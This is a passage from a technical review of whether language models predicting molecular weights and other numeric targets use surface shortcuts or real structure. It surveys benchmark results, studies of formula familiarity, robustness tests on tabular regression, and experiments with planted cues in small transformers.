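Matching two strings on length rules out only length as a cue. A regression on character counts would still easily separate propane from bromomethane if the examples included bromine. Ruling out character counts as well requires two strings with the same characters in a different order, such as those for 1-butanol and diethyl ether. But these two molecules contain the same atoms, so they have the same weight and can't be used to test weight prediction. In general, the atoms and bonds that the characters show nearly determine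 the weight, so matched pairs help distinguish atom counting from reliance on length, but are of little help in detecting a fuller understanding of the structure.

Strings with the same number of characters can also have different numbers of tokens. For example, one tokenizer might encode CCC as a single token but split CBr into two. To rule out token counting, a researcher has to match the pairs using the tokenizer of the model under test, and a pair that matches for one model may not match for another.

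The choice of notation changes the token count far more. Raja and colleagues ran 1,000 molecules through the tokenizer of the Qwen3 models. The median was 28 tokens in the standard form of SMILES and 101 in SELFIES, a notation designed so that every string describes a valid molecule. A prompt could therefore show its examples in SMILES and its test molecule in SELFIES, and a model that relied on token counts should then badly overestimate the weight. However, all 16 models that Raja and colleagues tested counted atoms least accurately in SELFIES, so a wrong answer might only mean that the model can't read the notation. Overestimates in proportion to the extra tokens would be much better evidence of reliance on token counts than errors in general.

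### Asking about the structure directly

All of these tests use the numbers a model predicts to infer its method. Another approach is to ask the model about the molecule itself, because a model that can't find the atoms and bonds in a string can't be predicting from them.

*MolecularIQ* has 5,111 questions about 849 molecules, and software can check every answer exactly. Some questions ask for a count, such as the number of carbon atoms or rings. Others ask which atoms have a certain feature, or ask the model to write a molecule that meets a condition. Most counting questions are paired with one that asks for the positions of the same features in the same molecule. Someone can guess from the look of a molecule's string that it has two branch points, but guessing the right atoms is much harder.

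The researchers tested 38 open models. Here are the scores of the best three and of the best model specialized in chemistry:

| Model | All questions | Counting | Locating atoms | Writing a molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, high reasoning | 47.5% | 46.8% | 42.5% | 53.7% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 39.2% | 37.1% | 34.5% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37.1% | 36.4% | 30.2% | 45.5% |
| ChemDFM-R-14B | 8.7% | 12.9% | 2.8% | 10.5% |

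The overall scores understate how well the models did, because many questions ask for two, three or five things and count as correct only if every part is right. On questions about composition, such as counting atoms, the top models scored 70–90%. Reasoning also made a big difference. GPT-OSS 120B scored only 26.5% at the medium reasoning setting.

For the leading models, locating atoms was only a little harder than counting them. This suggests that most of their correct counts came from finding the right parts of the molecule. The paper draws the same conclusion, but it also found that all ten leading models did worse when the spelling of the SMILES changed, which looks like a reliance on familiar patterns.

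The two findings are compatible, because a model may work through the structure and still do so more reliably in the usual spelling. Some respellings are also harder for anyone to read, because they add brackets or move neighbouring atoms apart. The most informative change is the mildest one, which only renumbers the rings, turning NC(=O)c1cccnc1 into NC(=O)c8cccnc8. The length, the order of the atoms and the molecule stay the same, so this change should not affect a model that has fully worked out the structure, but scores fell here too.

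Smaller models do far worse on basic questions. In *Back to Basics*, Wang, Feng and Wei (2026) asked seven models, most with 6 to 8 billion parameters, to count the non-hydrogen atoms in molecules. Qwen3-8B was right 6% of the time and off by 12 atoms on average. None of the seven produced a correct molecular formula. Raja and colleagues report a much higher accuracy of 80–90% for counting atoms in SMILES, partly because they asked about particular elements. When Wang and colleagues asked that narrower question, Qwen3-8B was right 52% of the time.

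Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on structural tasks. The trained model converted SMILES strings into complete lists of atoms and bonds 95% of the time, but counted the atoms correctly only 42% of the time. Parsing a structure and counting its parts are therefore separate skills, and a model that gets a weight wrong may still have parsed the molecule correctly. Its atom counts were off by only 1.2 on average, and errors of that size barely lower a correlation with molecular weight.

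*Improving Chemical Understanding of LLMs via SMILES Parsing* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2025) reports a similar gap between trained and untrained models. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4o found the length of the longest carbon chain 29% of the time and converted a respelled SMILES string to its standard form 11% of the time. Much smaller models reached 99% and 95% after training on these tasks. The text format therefore doesn't prevent models from doing these tasks, and the early failures probably reflect what the models had been trained on.

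Recent large models are better still. *MolOpt-Eval* (2026) tested 14 frontier models and reports an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1 for reading two-dimensional structure. F1 penalizes both missed features and false ones. The same models scored below 0.40 at identifying how a molecule interacts with a protein in three dimensions, but only the first result matters for molecular weight. An inability to read SMILES is therefore unlikely to explain failures in the strongest current models, though they may still use a quicker cue when one is available.

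### Changing one atom

A shortcut should also show up when a molecule changes slightly. In *Do LLMs Truly Generalize in the Molecular Domain?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered molecules that models had seen in training, while keeping their SMILES valid. They varied the graph edit distance, which is the smallest number of changes to atoms and bonds that turns one molecule into the other, from one to five. The tasks included predicting a drug-likeness score and translating between molecules and their systematic chemical names.

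Even a single edit could substantially reduce performance. Li and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable only in a narrow region around the molecules they were trained on. In-context tuning, which anchors predictions on structurally similar molecules, widened this region somewhat but did not remove the problem.

This is good evidence of fragility, but memorization could produce the same result as a shortcut. The original molecules were in the training data and the edited ones generally were not, so a model that had memorized its training answers would also do worse after one edit. A fairer comparison would include unedited molecules that the model had never seen. If the model did equally badly on those, the edit would not explain the drop. Edited molecules can also be chemically unusual, which makes some properties harder to predict by any method.

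Molecular weight avoids the last difficulty, because the correct answer changes by a known amount however odd the molecule is. Changing the last letter of CCO (ethanol) gives CCN (ethylamine), CCS (ethanethiol) or CCI (iodoethane). All four strings have three characters, but the molecular weights are 46.07, 45.09, 62.13 and 155.97. Adding a double bond to CCC (propane) gives CC=C (propene), which is one character longer but 2.02 units lighter. A model that adds up atomic masses should predict all four changes exactly, whereas one that uses string length would predict no change for the first three and an increase for the last.

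## Evidence outside chemistry: rare formulas, renamed variables and tables of numbers

Arithmetic questions and plain tables of numbers contain no molecules to recognize and no strings whose length reveals the answer, so experiments on them can isolate causes that a molecular prompt mixes together, such as how familiar a formula is or how many inputs the model must combine.

### How often a number appears in training text

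A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on three small models from the research group EleutherAI, whose 800 gigabytes of training text are public. The researchers counted how often each number occurs in that text and asked the models to multiply or add pairs of numbers below 100. They then measured the gap

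Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B, the largest of the three models, answered 36% of the multiplication questions correctly, and the gap was 78 percentage points. Its accuracy was more than 20 points higher on questions containing the number 24 than on those containing 23, although even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the training text.

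Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Round numbers such as 10 and 20 are common in text and also easy to multiply, so part of the gap may be unrelated to frequency. Ease of multiplication doesn't explain the difference between 24 and 23 very well, though.

A second experiment in the same study bears more directly on transformed targets. In some prompts the researchers replaced "plus" or "times" with the symbol #, so that the model had to infer the operation from the examples:

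| Task | Accuracy, 2 examples | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, written "plus" | 88% | 89% | 16 points |
| Addition, written # | 8% | 26% | 39 points |
| Multiplication, written "times" | 36% | 41% | 73 points |
| Multiplication, written # | 3% | 11% | 40 points |

The sums and their answers are the same with or without the symbol, so the drop from 89% to 26% must come mostly from not knowing which operation to apply. A prompt that shows squared molecular weights without mentioning squares creates the same difficulty, and a model can fail there without having used a shortcut. Today's models are much larger than GPT-J-6B and would easily recognize addition from 16 examples, but squares are harder to recognize when the model first has to work out the weights.

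The researchers also asked GPT-J-6B to convert units of time, which means multiplying by a constant. With 16 examples, it converted decades to years perfectly, and common numbers had no advantage. It converted years to months correctly only 57% of the time, and common numbers had an advantage of 59 points. Multiplying by ten only requires adding a zero to the text, a surface rule that always gives the right answer.

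### A familiar formula and a rare one

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, compared two formulas that differ only slightly:

common: c(x) = (9/5)x + 32

rare: r(x) = (7/5)x + 31

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so training text contains many examples of it. The rare one has no special use. GPT-4 applied the common formula correctly 33% of the time and the rare one 0% of the time. For an input of 328, it correctly answered 622.4 with the common formula, but with the rare one it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

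The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped...* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covers five models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all did significantly better on the common formula than on the rare one. Llama 3 did only slightly better on the common formula, a difference that could be due to chance, and Gemini 1.0 did badly on both formulas.

The rare formula is an affine transformation of the common one:

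r(x) = (7/9) × c(x) + 55/9

So the inputs stay the same, while the targets shrink and shift a little. A line fitted to examples would fit the new targets just as well. The prompt also stated the formula, so the models didn't have to infer it, and multiplying by 7/5 is about as hard as multiplying by 9/5. Familiarity is the most likely remaining explanation.

Models could do better on a common formula because the formula is familiar or because its answers are. To separate the two, McCoy and colleagues ran another version with different inputs for each formula, chosen so that the correct answers were the same. GPT-3.5 scored 60% on the common formula and 1% on the rare one, and GPT-4 scored 44% and 0%, so the gap came from the formula itself.

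These scores count only exact answers, which makes the failure look more complete than it was. The answer of 457.6 is about 7% too low. If a model made errors of that size on every input, in both directions, its answers would still correlate with the correct ones at about 0.99. A study that measured only correlation could have missed the effect.

Some of GPT-4's mistakes on the common formula also look like slips in a real calculation. For 558, 842 and 977 it wrote 1046.4, 1517.6 and 1750.6, but the correct values are 1036.4, 1547.6 and 1790.6. Only the tens digit is wrong each time. A rough estimate would be unlikely to get the last two digits right, though three published examples are weak evidence.

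### Why familiar answers win

McCoy and colleagues explain these effects with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output is proportional to the product of two factors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. When only one answer is possible, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, so the second should make no difference. But a model's estimate of the fit is never perfect, so common answers have an advantage.

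Suppose a model counting the items in a list estimates that 29 fits twice as well as 30. If 30 is five times as common in text as 29, the combined odds favour 30 by five to two. GPT-4 made this error when counting 29 letters, answering 30. When it counted words, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how common the correct number is, and an absolute rank correlation of 0.70 with how large that number is.

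Transforming a molecular weight usually turns a familiar number into an unfamiliar one. Chemistry texts often give morphine's weight as 285.34, but its square, 81418.9156, probably appears almost nowhere. A model that is uncertain whether the values are squares will therefore tend to predict the ordinary weight. An affine transformation can have the same effect.

GPT-4 put words in alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time but in reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. McCoy and colleagues found about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order in a large collection of web text. Sorting numbers provides a good control because ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, so reversing an order is not hard in itself.

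Naming a formula can also help. McCoy and colleagues told the models that (9/5)x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and tested only temperatures above 500 that were not multiples of ten, which people rarely write about. Both GPT models did much better than without the hint. Either the name gave them access to a general skill, or they had memorized even these unusual pairs of temperatures, which the researchers could not rule out. Oddly, a sentence that only told the models to return an answer based on an input also raised accuracy, though by less.

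### Reasoning models and the difference from surface cues

OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, mostly closed the gap between common and rare tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...*, tested it on the same pairs of tasks. It scored about the same on both linear formulas and used almost the same number of tokens for each.

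When the researchers made other tasks harder, o1 again did better on the common versions. For example, it did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order once every word began with the same letter. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 92% of the time when the message was a likely piece of text and 47% when it was an unlikely one. McCoy and colleagues didn't test harder versions of the linear formulas, so a gap could reappear with longer numbers.

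Current models are much stronger than o1 and are unlikely to get a formula like (7/5)x + 31 wrong when they can write out their working. But many prediction experiments tell the model to output only a number, which makes its situation more like GPT-4's.

This preference for the familiar differs from using a surface cue. The text "328" doesn't indicate the answer the way a string's length indicates a molecule's approximate weight. The model does better because it has seen the formula or the answer before, so even a small change to the arithmetic can remove the advantage. A simple cue rule fitted to the examples would survive an affine change, as explained earlier, so a large drop in performance after one suggests that the model relied on familiar values or formulas instead.

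### Renamed variables and reordered examples

Irrelevant changes to a prompt can also alter a model's predictions. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, created artificial data with ten input variables and a target that is a weighted sum of them plus some noise:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β₁₀X₁₀ + ε

The noise ε had a standard deviation of 0.1, so even a perfect method has a mean absolute error of about 0.08. With normally distributed inputs, linear regression trained on 4,000 rows reached 0.079, and always guessing the average gave 1.53. GPT-4o-mini had an error of 0.92 with 10 examples in the prompt and 0.93 with 500, so the extra examples didn't help. A standard formula gives an error of about 0.12 for least squares with 20 examples. Further training on all 4,000 rows reduced GPT-4o-mini's error to 0.12.

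The researchers then made five changes that leave the task the same. This is how much GPT-4o-mini's average error changed, up or down, when the inputs followed a normal distribution:

| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Trained on 4,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the variables, from "X0" to "First_Variable" and so on | 26% | 28% | 29% | 2% |
| Shuffle the order of the variables | 3% | 0.1% | 12% | 0.1% |
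| Round from 15 decimals to 10 | 2% | 6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Write the data as JSON, a format for structured data | 6% | 8% | 6% | 24% |
| Change the order of the examples | 34% | 26% | 10% | 5% |

Renaming the variables had the largest effect, 82%, in prompts with 10 examples and inputs from a more skewed distribution. On the same skewed data, reversing the order of the 10 examples raised the error from 0.87 to 1.48, almost as bad as always guessing the average. Telling the model that the examples were in no particular order reduced the error only to 1.26.

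Ten examples are barely enough to determine ten coefficients, so large changes in that case are not too surprising. The 82% figure also comes from a single set of examples and one small model. With Llama-3-8B, another small model, renaming the variables changed the error by less than 3%. But a 29% change with 500 examples is hard to explain by a shortage of examples, and most of the changes were larger than the random variation between identical runs.

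Liu and colleagues also tested TabPFN, the network pre-trained on artificial tables. It doesn't read variable names, so the comparison covers only the order of the data and the number of decimals. These results are for the skewed data:

| Method | Examples | Mean absolute error | Effect of shuffling the variables | Effect of reordering the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 0.77 | 8.6% | 32% |
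| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 0.68 | 9.8% | 3.7% |
| TabPFN | 20 | 0.70 | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| TabPFN | 4,000 | 0.09 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Random forest | 4,000 | 0.48 | 0.01% | 0.15% |

The random forest had 200 times as many examples as the language models, which makes its stability look better. TabPFN is a fairer comparison because it had the same 20 examples, and it was about as accurate as the language models and more stable. Liu and colleagues conclude that even TabPFN falls short, because a sound method should give the same answer whatever the order. That standard is reasonable in principle, but a change of 0.2% would rarely matter in practice.

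The likely cause in Llama is uneven attention. When the model generated its answer, its attention scores were higher for the first and last examples in the prompt than for those in the middle, and also higher for the first and last variables within each example.

Transforming the target values changes the digits in a prompt and often its wording. These results suggest that such changes might alter the error by a quarter even when the task stays the same, so researchers should measure that variation before attributing a similar drop in performance to a shortcut.

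### Tables with many columns

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) studied why language models do worse than simple statistical methods on ordinary tables. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of labelled rows and asked it to classify new rows in a single response, without tools. The model had to output a label such as 0 or 1 instead of predicting a quantity.

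Garnelo and Czarnecki first checked for memorized data. They hid every row of one class, so that no method could learn from the prompt that the class existed, then asked for the labels of the hidden rows. Eight conventional methods got none right. Claude got almost all of them right for two famous datasets, about iris flowers and breast cancer, and many right for two others. They dropped these four datasets, along with four on which no conventional method beat guessing, and added twenty artificial datasets with two columns each to the remaining eleven.

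They scored each method on a scale where 0 means always choosing the most common class and 1 means matching the best conventional method:

score = (accuracy − accuracy of the most common class) / (best conventional accuracy − accuracy of the most common class)

They then tested five possible causes of the failures:

| Possible cause | What the researchers changed | Result for Claude |
|---|---|---|
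| The classes overlap | Moved one class away from the others in five steps | Slightly better, but still far behind with no overlap |
| The model can't read a table written as text | Added a column containing the answer | Nearly perfect, even with 60 columns |
| The numbers have too many digits | Rounded to 1, 4 or 8 decimals | No effect |
| The model has too many rows to label at once | Asked for all, half or a quarter of them | Scores of 0.42, 0.41 and 0.41 |
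| The table has too many columns | Mixed the columns into fewer or more new ones | Worse as columns increased |

In the last test, each new column was a random weighted sum of the original ones. The researchers also ran this test on the twenty artificial datasets, expanding two columns into as many as 64. The extra columns add no information because they are all computed from the original two. All eight conventional methods did as well as before or better, while Claude's accuracy fell. With about 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most of the real datasets than always choosing the most common class.

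The overall trend on the real datasets is noisy. The correlation between the number of columns and the score was −0.21, so the number of columns accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores. The evidence is more convincing than the correlation alone, because the trend was downward on every dataset and Claude was the only method that got worse with more columns.

With two columns, Claude behaved much like a method based on distance, which gives a new point the label of the points near it. Its labels matched those of a Gaussian process, which makes smooth predictions from nearby examples, on 91.6% of points, and matched the label of the nearest example on 91.0%. But most sensible methods agree over most of a simple two-dimensional map and differ only near the boundaries, so 91% agreement doesn't identify Claude's method very precisely.

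When the tables had more columns, none of 252 versions of conventional methods matched Claude's answers on more than 64.8% of rows. Adding random errors that increased with the number of columns raised the agreement by less than one percentage point. Distance-based methods did not get worse in the column test, so if Claude was using one, it must have carried it out badly when it had many numbers to compare.

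The setup limits how far these results apply. Garnelo and Czarnecki limited each request to 60 seconds and 16,000 output tokens, which leaves little room to work through a large table by hand. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and a model that can run code could use a conventional method instead. Garnelo works for a company that builds specialized models for tables, though the memorization check and the published prompts make the study fairly easy to repeat.

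### What this implies about number format

A common view is that language models predict numbers poorly because neither their tokens nor the usual training objective encodes numerical distance. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2026) lists this as a known limitation and mentions continuous representations of numbers as one remedy.

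The rounding tests count against one version of this view, that long decimals in the input confuse the model. Rounding made no difference to Claude on tables and usually made little difference to GPT-4o-mini. Vacareanu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 still fitted functions to examples well when they gave numbers to five decimal places instead of two.

Rounding tests only part of the view. A table rounded to one decimal place still reaches the model as tokens that don't encode magnitude, and a model that outputs only class labels never has to write a long number. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a model can write out a nine-digit squared weight. It also doesn't test the effect of the values' sign and scale, which seemed to matter for atomization energies.

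Notation can affect accuracy in arithmetic. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply two three-digit numbers, it was right 46% of the time with digits, 39% with lowercase words, and 17% with words in alternating capitals, such as "tWo HuNdReD". Exact digits also matter for some target transformations, such as the sine, but a row's class rarely depends on the fourth decimal place of its values.

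### The case for language models as capable regressors

Vacareanu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that language models can learn numerical relations from examples. They gave twelve language models 50 examples of a function and asked for the next value, repeating each test 100 times with new random data. In one test, the target depended linearly on one of three inputs. Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression, 2.26 for GPT-4, 2.58 for gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees) and 5.32 for a random forest.

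Beating a random forest here is not very impressive, because a random forest predicts averages of the example values and so approximates a straight line poorly with 50 examples. Claude also came within 0.02 of linear regression, which is much better evidence because the target typically varied by tens of units. Claude had to discover which inputs mattered, too.

It did well on curved functions too. One standard test function is

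y = √[ x₁² + (x₂x₃ − 1/(x₂x₄))² ]

On this function, only one conventional method beat Claude, a linear regression that also received powers and products of the inputs.

Could the models have memorized the test functions? Vacareanu and colleagues made several checks:

- They invented five new functions. Claude 3 Opus had the best average rank on these, 6.4, ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet at 6.8 and gradient boosting at 8.4.
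- They told the models the name of the standard dataset, which should help a model that had memorized it. After correction for the number of comparisons, no difference was statistically significant.
- They tested Falcon 40B, whose developers had released its training data. It beat simple rules such as predicting the average, and on a linear function of one input it also beat gradient boosting and random forests.

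The new functions are the best evidence of the three, because a model can't have memorized the values of a function that did not exist before. The naming test is weaker, since a model could recognize a function from its values alone. *Learning vs Retrieval* (2024), a follow-up on regression from examples, reports signs that models recognize data they have seen before, even when given only bare sequences of numbers.

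The models did not seem to be copying similar examples either. Vacareanu and colleagues compared them with 70 versions of nearest-neighbour averaging, and language models took the top nine places on all but one dataset. This result is compatible with the distance-based behaviour that Garnelo and Czarnecki found in two dimensions, because a Gaussian process also relies on nearby points but can follow a smooth curve far better than an average.

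Asking a model how it reached its answer doesn't reliably reveal its method. For the rising line with waves on it, Claude 3 Opus explained that it was fitting a straight line and predicted 40.69. When told to output only a number, it predicted 30.91, close to the true value of 30.86. Garnelo and Czarnecki found a similar problem with the newer Claude Opus 4.6, whose stated rule matched the pattern in the data on only 6 of 20 simple tasks.

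Results differ on how much extra examples help. Vacareanu and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept improving up to 500 examples, while Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini did not improve between 20 and 500.

The number of inputs may explain much of this disagreement. Claude 3 nearly matched linear regression with three inputs. Nearest-neighbour averaging was competitive on only one dataset, where the target depended on five inputs and only the two Claude models beat every version of the method. GPT-4o-mini did poorly with ten inputs, and Claude Opus 4.6 was mostly guessing with 16 or more. These results come from different models and tasks, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the column experiment well.

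Predicting weight from the character counts of a SMILES string requires a separate coefficient for each kind of character. If the column result carries over to strings, a model that answers immediately would have difficulty learning 20 coefficients from 60 examples. Near-perfect predictions would then be easier to explain by atomic masses the model had already learned, or by string length, which needs only one coefficient.

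In a small experiment close to this situation, Vacareanu and colleagues assigned a hidden number to each of five letters and made the target a weighted sum of the input letters' numbers. The language models beat crude rules such as predicting the average, but that is a much lower bar than the near-perfect scores on molecular weight.

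## Models trained on controlled tasks, and measurements inside them

Outsiders can't check which cues were in a commercial language model's training data, because they don't have access to it. Researchers who train their own model choose every example, so they can plant a cue that always gives the right answer during training. They can then test the model on examples where the cue no longer predicts the answer, and see whether its answers follow the cue or the task. These models are less realistic, because they are usually small and learn a single artificial task.

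### Planted shortcuts

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(3), 4), keeping only the last digit of each result. They compared two models with the same six-layer design. The chain-of-thought model writes every step into one text, called the trace, and can read all of it. The recursive model starts a new text for each sub-calculation and passes back only the result, so it can read only the current step.

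The chain-of-thought model, trained on traces of up to 595 tokens, was 99.6% accurate on calculations just below that limit but only 24.5% accurate at 1.25 to 1.5 times the limit, where the recursive model still scored 99.3%. Yang and colleagues point out that such a drop doesn't show what the model had learned, so they planted six cues. A drop in accuracy on transformed molecular weights doesn't show what a model has learned either.

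In the simplest case, the last step is add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is the result of a long sub-calculation. During training, the researchers chose Y so that the answer always equalled Z. If Z is 7, its square ends in 9 and the square of 9 ends in 1, so Y is 6 and the answer is 7. The model can get 7 by doing this arithmetic or by copying it from earlier in the trace. In the test, Y is random. If Y is 2, the correct answer is 3, but copying still gives 7. The recursive model can't copy, because its last step contains only the 1, which could equally have come from 1, 3 or 9.

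Here are the results for all six cues, each tested on 300 expressions with the cue intact and 300 with it broken:

| Planted cue | Chain-of-thought accuracy, cue intact | Chain-of-thought accuracy, cue broken | Recursive accuracy, cue broken | Gap, in points | Chain-of-thought answers that match the broken cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier result that can be copied | 100.0% | 7.0% | 87.3% | 80.3 | 92.7% |
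| A number inside a hidden helper step | 99.7% | 0.3% | 86.0% | 85.7 | 99.3% |
| The sum of the first three intermediate results | 100.0% | 10.3% | 95.7% | 85.3 | 88.0% |
| The sum of the last three intermediate results | 100.0% | 1.0% | 99.7% | 98.7 | 79.7% |
| The sum of the positions where an intermediate result is 0 | 100.0% | 14.7% | 97.0% | 82.3 | 69.7% |
| Whether the answer sits at an even or odd position in the trace | 100.0% | 9.7% | 99.7% | 90.0 | 90.3% |

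The last column is the best evidence of a shortcut, because the cue predicts which wrong answer the model gives. Random guessing would match the cue about 10% of the time in the first five rows and 50% in the last. In the fourth row, though, about a fifth of the answers were neither correct nor equal to the cue, so the cue doesn't explain every error.

The even-or-odd cue most resembles string length, because the position of the answer depends on how many tokens come before it. A transformer can evidently learn to use such a property instead of arithmetic. But this cue was perfect in training, whereas length predicts molecular weight only roughly, which leaves some error that a model can reduce by learning the real rule.

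Yang and colleagues attribute the preference for cues to simplicity. Several rules fit the training data, and learning tends to find the one with the shortest description. They prove that if a rule fits the data and is shorter than any fitting rule based on the current step alone, removing the surrounding text must change its answer to at least one training problem. The recursive model avoids this only if the cue is missing from the text it sees. In versions the researchers excluded from their results, the last step indirectly revealed the hidden number, so the recursive model could learn the same shortcut.

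Tests exposed these shortcuts by changing the inputs so that the cue and the answer no longer agreed. Transforming the targets would not have exposed any of them, because the cue would still have determined the new answer. An equivalent test for molecules would use strings whose length is misleading, such as CBr for bromomethane.

### Multiplication, one digit at a time

Models also learn easy patterns that nobody deliberately put in the training data. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits, then scored each digit of the answer separately. Accuracy was above 95% for the first and last digits but fell to about 10% for the middle digits, no better than guessing.

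Some digits of a product depend on much less of the input than others. In 47 × 56 = 2632, the last digit follows from 7 × 6 = 42, and 40 × 50 = 2000 is enough to get the first. The 6 and the 3 in the middle require all four partial products (2000, 240, 350 and 42). Deng and colleagues measure this by keeping a few input digits, setting the rest to zero and multiplying:

Q = share of examples in which the reduced product has the right digit at the chosen position

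The last digits of the two inputs give Q = 1 for the last digit of a product, but no small set of input digits gives a Q close to 1 for a middle digit. The models' accuracy varied across digit positions in the same way. Deng and colleagues conclude that models learn the easiest patterns first, add more complex ones as training continues, and never learn the multiplication algorithm.

The last part of that conclusion goes too far. A model that was learning ordinary long multiplication would also master the last digit early, because long multiplication computes it from the same two digits. That rule is always correct, so it isn't a shortcut in the usual sense. The results show the order in which these models learn, and that order is compatible with their having only partly learned an algorithm. The models are also old, and they were trained on at most 64,800 examples.

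This trouble with the middle digits can't explain a steep fall in correlation on squared weights. Morphine's squared weight, for example, is 81418.9156. A model that wrote the first two digits correctly and guessed the other seven would almost never give an exact answer, but it would be wrong by at most 0.7%, so its correlation with the true values would barely fall. The sine of the weight, however, has no easy digits, because changing any digit of the weight before the decimal point can change the sine completely.

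### Perfect on some inputs, wrong on the rest

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained small transformers on a harder calculation and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The task comes from the Collatz sequence, a famous puzzle in number theory. Start with an odd number n, replace it by (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halve until the result is odd again. For example, 13 becomes 20, then 10, then 5. With k steps of the first kind and k′ halvings, the answer is

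κ(n) = [ (3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1 ] / 2^k′

For 13, k is 1 and k′ is 2. Both counts depend only on the last binary digits of n.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, one for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each. The choice of base alone moved accuracy from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases such as 24 and 32. When they grouped the inputs by a long enough string of final binary digits, each model scored either above 95% or below 1% on every group. The base-11 model, for instance, solved the cases where k is 1 or 2 and k′ is 1. Those cases make up 37.5% of odd numbers, and the model's overall accuracy was 37%.

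The wrong answers were also systematic. When a number needed more halvings than a model had learned, the model usually stopped at the largest count it had learned. The base-11 model would therefore probably answer 10 for 13, twice the correct answer. In odd bases, about 70% of errors were the correct answer multiplied by a power of two. In over 90% of failures across all the models, the model calculated correctly but used the wrong counts.

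Charton and Narayanan conclude that their models do not rely on shortcuts. Their conclusion is convincing for the formula itself, because a rough statistical guess would not be wrong by exact powers of two. But the models have no general method for finding k and k′. They handle the common cases and treat rarer ones as if they were common, which is close to what people usually mean by a shortcut.

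This kind of analysis could also be used in tests of transformed targets. An average score may combine near-perfect predictions for some molecules with failure on others, and grouping the test set, for example by number of rings, can reveal this. Wrong answers can also match a recognizable calculation. If a model answers 285.34 when the target is morphine's squared weight, it has found the right weight but not squared it. A line fitted to string length would almost never produce that number.

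A target that looks mathematically simpler can be harder to learn. Charton and Narayanan trained other models to output only k and k′, which requires no arithmetic. Accuracy in bases 30 and 46 was 56%, compared with 89% on the full calculation. In odd bases the models always answered "1 and 1" and never exceeded 25%. The researchers suspect that training gets stuck on this answer because it is fully correct a quarter of the time and gets at least one count right three quarters of the time. The difficulty seems to come from how training scores partly correct answers. This isn't a target transformation in the strict sense, since the two counts can't be computed from the original answer alone.

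### How training penalizes numerical errors

The usual training objective ignores a digit's place value, as explained earlier. For a number with digits d₁ to d_K, the loss is

−Σ ln P(dᵢ | the input and the earlier digits)

A correct digit with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, wherever it is in the number. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *MOMATUNE* with 0.4271. Raising the first decimal digit by one changes the value by 23.4%, and raising the fourth changes it by 0.0234%, yet each change affects a single token. Larger tokens have the same problem. If the decimals of 0.427132 are split into 427 and 132, raising either group by one changes one token, but the effect on the value is a thousand times larger for the first group.

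To test whether models represent this difference internally, Lyu and colleagues edited either the first or the fourth significant digit of values in particle-physics records. They measured how far each edit moved the model's average last-layer activity, then divided the shift for the first digit by the shift for the fourth. In seven models without extra training, the ratio was between 1.12 and 2.14. Models with single-digit tokens did no better as a group than those with three-digit tokens.

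After the researchers further trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to predict every token of similar records, including all the measurements, the ratio rose from 2.08 to 13.83. It rose to 17.82 when they also shuffled the order of the measurements, though the difference between 13.83 and 17.82 could be due to chance. The model also got better at filling in hidden values. Before this training, it came within 10% of the true value 10.6% of the time, which is worse than the 21.2% from always filling in a typical value for that measurement. With shuffled training, it reached 44.8%.

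This training used the ordinary token loss throughout, which doesn't account for numerical distance. A model can still learn which digits matter if it has to predict enough related numbers. The ratio is limited evidence because it measures movement in the model's internal activity, not errors in its predictions. There is also no reason to expect a good model's ratio to reach 1,000.

The alternative is to put distance into the loss itself. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called RAFT. It multiplies each candidate number y by the probability the model gives it, adds up the results, and penalizes the squared distance from the true value y*:

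loss = ( y* − Σ y × P(y | input) )²

Suppose a customer gave a product one star, and the model puts half of its probability on 1. If the other half is on 2, the average is 1.5 and the squared error is 0.25. If the other half is on 5, the average is 3 and the squared error is 4. The token loss is 0.69 in both cases.

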